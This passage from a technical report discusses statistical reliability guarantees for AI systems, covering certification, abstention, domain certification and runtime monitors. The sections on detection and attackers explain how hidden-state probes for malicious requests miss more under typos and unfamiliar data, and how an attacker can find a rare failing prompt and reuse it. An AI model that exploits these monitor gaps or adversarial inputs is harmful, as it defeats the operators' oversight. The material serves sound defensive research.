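A developer who knows the relevant groups of inputs but not how common each will be can also obtain a separate guarantee for each group. If the system fails at most 10% of the time in every group, it fails at most 10% of the time in any mix of them. Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples each group needs for an 80% chance of obtaining its guarantee. With a true error rate of 5%, a single group needs 179 examples, while fifty groups need 450 each. With a true error rate of 9%, close to the 10% limit, fifty groups need 13,407 each.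 Separate guarantees don't cover changes in the mix of inputs within a group.

### A certified radius around one input

A certificate for a single input proves that the model's answer stays the same under every change to that input smaller than some radius, including changes chosen by an attacker. It holds regardless of how common the input is. The smoothing bound for a model's weights has a counterpart that gives such a radius for images. The certificate doesn't show that the original answer was right, and each new input needs a new certificate.

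This approach works poorly for text because text has no good measure of distance. A radius measured in words includes edits that should change the answer, such as adding "not", and leaves out many faithful paraphrases. It also contains a huge number of texts. If each word of a 20-word sentence has 50 possible substitutes, there are 475,000 ways to replace two words and over 142 million ways to replace three.

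In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that exact verification methods for neural networks don't scale to language models, lose too much precision and need access to weights that companies keep private. They also think most of the properties tested in that earlier work are too simple to be useful, such as stability when words are swapped for others on a list. Their software samples prompts from a distribution the user specifies, then calculates a confidence interval for how often the model behaves well. For example, they found with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that can process images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in simulated right turns in the rain.

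Chaudhary and colleagues call this kind of statistical result the strongest guarantee attainable in real deployments. But it holds only for the distribution the user specified, so the B-fold rule applies as soon as real prompts differ from that distribution.

### Abstaining on doubtful inputs

A system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can easily meet a limit on wrong answers by answering almost nothing. They therefore ask for two guarantees, that at most a share α of the answers given are wrong and that the system answers at least a share β of requests.

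They proved that knowing B is not enough to certify both promises in general, however many examples one collects. For example, suppose a system gets half of its test questions wrong and B is 2. New users might ask only the questions it gets right or only those it gets wrong, because either change just doubles the share of some questions. If every question is unique and nothing in the wording separates the two kinds, a list of the new users' questions looks the same in both cases.

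It becomes possible to certify the promises if the developer sorts inputs into groups beforehand and only the shares of the groups change. In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' method issued a certificate in 583 when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates was wrong. On real data, where the inputs changed from one set of reading questions (SQuAD) to another about news articles (NewsQA), the method issued no certificates. This was probably correct, since a later analysis suggested that the model could not have answered the required share accurately enough.

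Even when the inputs haven't changed, a system held to a high target may be able to act on only a few requests. Priye and colleagues tested an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B that chose the right tool call 83% of the time. With a guarantee of 70% correct calls, the agent could make all of its calls. With a guarantee of 80% it could make 79% of them, and with a guarantee of 90% it could make 17%.

A system can keep much more of its output by abstaining on parts of an answer instead of the whole. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied medical summaries written by Llama-3.3-70B. They wanted at most 15% of summaries to reach a doctor with an unflagged, unsupported statement. When they withheld doubtful summaries, they had to reject 28% to 84% of them to meet this target, depending on the data and the scoring rule. Flagging doubtful sentences instead meant marking 8% to 24% of sentences,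 and the doctor still received the draft.

### A limit that held without its guarantee

Bedi and colleagues also tested their system where its guarantee did not apply. One part of the system searches the patient's record for important statements missing from the summary and lists them for the doctor. The guarantee is that this part misses at most 15% of these omissions on average. The researchers set the thresholds on each of five document collections and used them unchanged on the other four. The average share missed stayed within the limit in 19 of these 20 tests and reached 15.5% in the other.

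A safety margin explains much of this success. The method must establish its limit with 95% confidence, which makes it cautious, and on familiar documents it left only 2% to 10% of omissions unlisted. Four of the 20 transfers were also to short radiology reports, where the unlisted share never exceeded 0.6% whichever thresholds the system used, so those four could hardly have failed.

The part that flags unsupported statements had a smaller margin. When its thresholds came from short documents and the test documents were long, the share of summaries with an unflagged error reached 17.5% in one of the five collections. Longer summaries have more sentences that could contain an error. If each sentence has a 0.5% chance of containing an unflagged error, 14% of 30-sentence summaries and 18% of 40-sentence summaries will have at least one.

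The system can also exceed the limit if the standard for what counts as an omission changes. The guarantee relies on labels from GPT-5. For records of doctor-patient conversations, the system missed 3.3% of omissions according to those labels but 21.0% according to one of two clinicians. Both figures come from the same documents, but the clinicians checked only 15 of these, so the second figure is uncertain.

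### A bound that holds for every prompt

For a system with a narrow purpose, it is possible to limit the probability of a given reply whatever the user writes. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this by checking the output instead of the input. Their method uses two models. The main one is a capable language model that reads the prompt x and gives a reply y the probability L(y | x). The other is a small "guide" model, trained only on text from the intended subject, which never sees the prompt and gives the reply the probability G(y). The method has three steps:

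1. The main model writes a reply of N tokens.
2. The system releases the reply if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a number that the operator chooses.
3. Otherwise the system discards it and tries again. After T failed attempts it declines to answer.

The proof is short. On any one attempt, the chance that the system releases a particular reply y is L(y | x) if y passes the check and zero if it doesn't. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance is within that limit either way. With up to T attempts, it is at most T times as large:

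probability of releasing y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise the limit. The table shows how the limit works for a 20-token reply with k = 5 and a single attempt.

| Guide model's typical probability per token | G(y) | Limit on the reply's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (on topic) | 2⁻⁶⁰ | None, because the formula exceeds 1 |
| 1/64 | 2⁻¹²⁰ | About one in a million |
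| 1/1,024 (far off topic) | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | About 10⁻³⁰ |

Emde and colleagues built a medical question-answering system from Llama-3-8B and a guide model with 184 million parameters. Without the check, it answered 73.4% of a set of medical research questions correctly. The researchers then capped the probability of each off-topic reply in a test collection at 10⁻⁵, and counted a question as correct only if the right answer also passed the check. The score fell to 66.7%, and to 47.7% when the cap was 10⁻¹⁰. An operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate a particular bad reply once a year needs a cap of about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

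The guarantee limits the probability of each reply separately. There may be an enormous number of ways to word a forbidden answer, and the chance of getting at least one of them is the sum of their individual chances. For the 20-token replies in the table, adding up the limits gives 2¹⁰⁰ times the guide model's total probability for all forbidden replies. The result is a useful limit only if it is below 1, which requires that total to be below about 10⁻³⁰, too small to check by sampling. Emde and colleagues accept that they cannot calculate the sum, so they certify the highest limit in a finite collection of off-topic examples. A forbidden reply outside that collection may have a higher limit.

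The guide model also evaluates a reply without its context. A tax assistant could therefore tell someone to shower "once a year", because the same words are a sensible answer about tax returns. A small guide model also can't reliably distinguish good medical advice from similar-sounding bad advice, so the method keeps a system on its subject but doesn't make its answers correct or safe. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject for the method to enforce.

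A change in users cannot weaken the limit, but it can make the system less useful. If patients start asking about a new treatment that is missing from the guide model's training data, the system may reject good answers.

### Detecting that a system has left its tested regime

A monitor could warn the operator when a guarantee no longer applies. This is easy if software can recognise the untested regime from the input. In the opening example, about one request in 2,000 should mix languages. If that share rises to 5%, about five of the next 100 requests will mix languages, and the operator can act before checking any answers.

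Detecting a change is much harder when the inputs look the same and only the answers have become wrong. Priye and colleagues' monitor, which had correct answers to check against for 5% of requests, detected a 2.5% change in the right answers within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Checking 5% of 2,000 requests gives 100 checked answers. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, the expected number of errors rises from 5 to 7.5, but chance alone typically moves that number by about 2, which easily hides the increase. Users therefore receive many wrong answers before the monitor has enough evidence.

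Some monitors are probes that read a model's hidden states, so they don't have to wait for checked answers. But a probe's measured accuracy also applies only to the kinds of input it was tested on. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to recognise malicious requests from the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. With its threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, it caught 97.4% of malicious ones. When the requests contained a few ordinary typing errors, it caught 85.4%, although the errors rarely changed what the model understood the user to want.

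David and colleagues recovered most of this loss by adding a short fixed text after each message and reading the hidden state at the end of that text, because typing errors disturb the hidden state mainly near the error. A detector trained this way caught 98.7% of malicious requests despite the typing errors. New sources of data reduced detection more. On collections not used in its training, the original detector caught only 38.9% of malicious requests at the same rate of false alarms, even without typing errors. Adding the fixed text raised this to 47.2%. When a monitor raises no alarm, the inputs may therefore still be familiar, or they may be too unfamiliar for it to classify reliably.

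### When someone chooses the inputs

An attacker who finds a rare prompt that makes the model fail can send it every time. If that prompt made up one in a million test inputs, it is a million times as common among the attacker's requests, so B is a million. All of those requests fail, even though the test result was correct.

Finding such a prompt may not take much skill. If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, 3,000 random attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and a deliberate search usually needs fewer. The attacker can then reuse the prompt or share it.

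Reweighting does not defend against an attacker, who can change the mix of inputs again after the developer has measured it. Abstention and monitoring help only until someone finds an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence or that the monitor fails to flag. A guarantee that covers every input in a stated set still holds whichever of those inputs the attacker picks, so a certified radius and domain certification are valuable despite their narrow scope.

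### Approving a system for stated conditions

Engineers in other fields deal with changing conditions partly by limiting where a system may operate. In the car industry, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to drive safely. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the same idea to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. The description should cover the intended users, the expected inputs and the tools the system relies on.

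This approach works best when software can enforce the conditions. GPT-6 Luna Decisions often changed its answer when the options appeared in reverse order, so an operator could approve it for one tested order and have a program always list the options that way. The summary system could reject documents longer than any in its calibration set. Rejecting untested inputs keeps B from becoming infinite, but the mix of inputs can still change within the approved conditions.

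The conditions that people can easily state may not be the ones that affect a model's behaviour. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft that use cameras to land, notes that engineers can set limits on position, speed and weather, but that these do not always match the range of the learned component's training data. A runway with unusual markings could satisfy every weather and speed limit and still look unlike anything in the training pictures. The paper adds that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Developers of a general-purpose assistant cannot fully specify them either, because users may ask about anything.

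Approval also has to expire. Pan and colleagues argue that the evidence for it is no longer valid once the model, the documents it searches or its tools change, and that the operator should then retest whatever the change affects. Before releasing a new model, the operator can do this by simulating a deployment with recent conversations. After release, the operator needs to record how much the system is used as well as how many times it fails, since ten failures in a thousand tasks and ten in a million call for different responses.

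Even good records can mislead if failures come in clusters. Pan and colleagues reanalysed reports of how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode during Californian road tests between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to be falling slightly, but after the researchers allowed for clustering, the trend was indistinguishable from no change.
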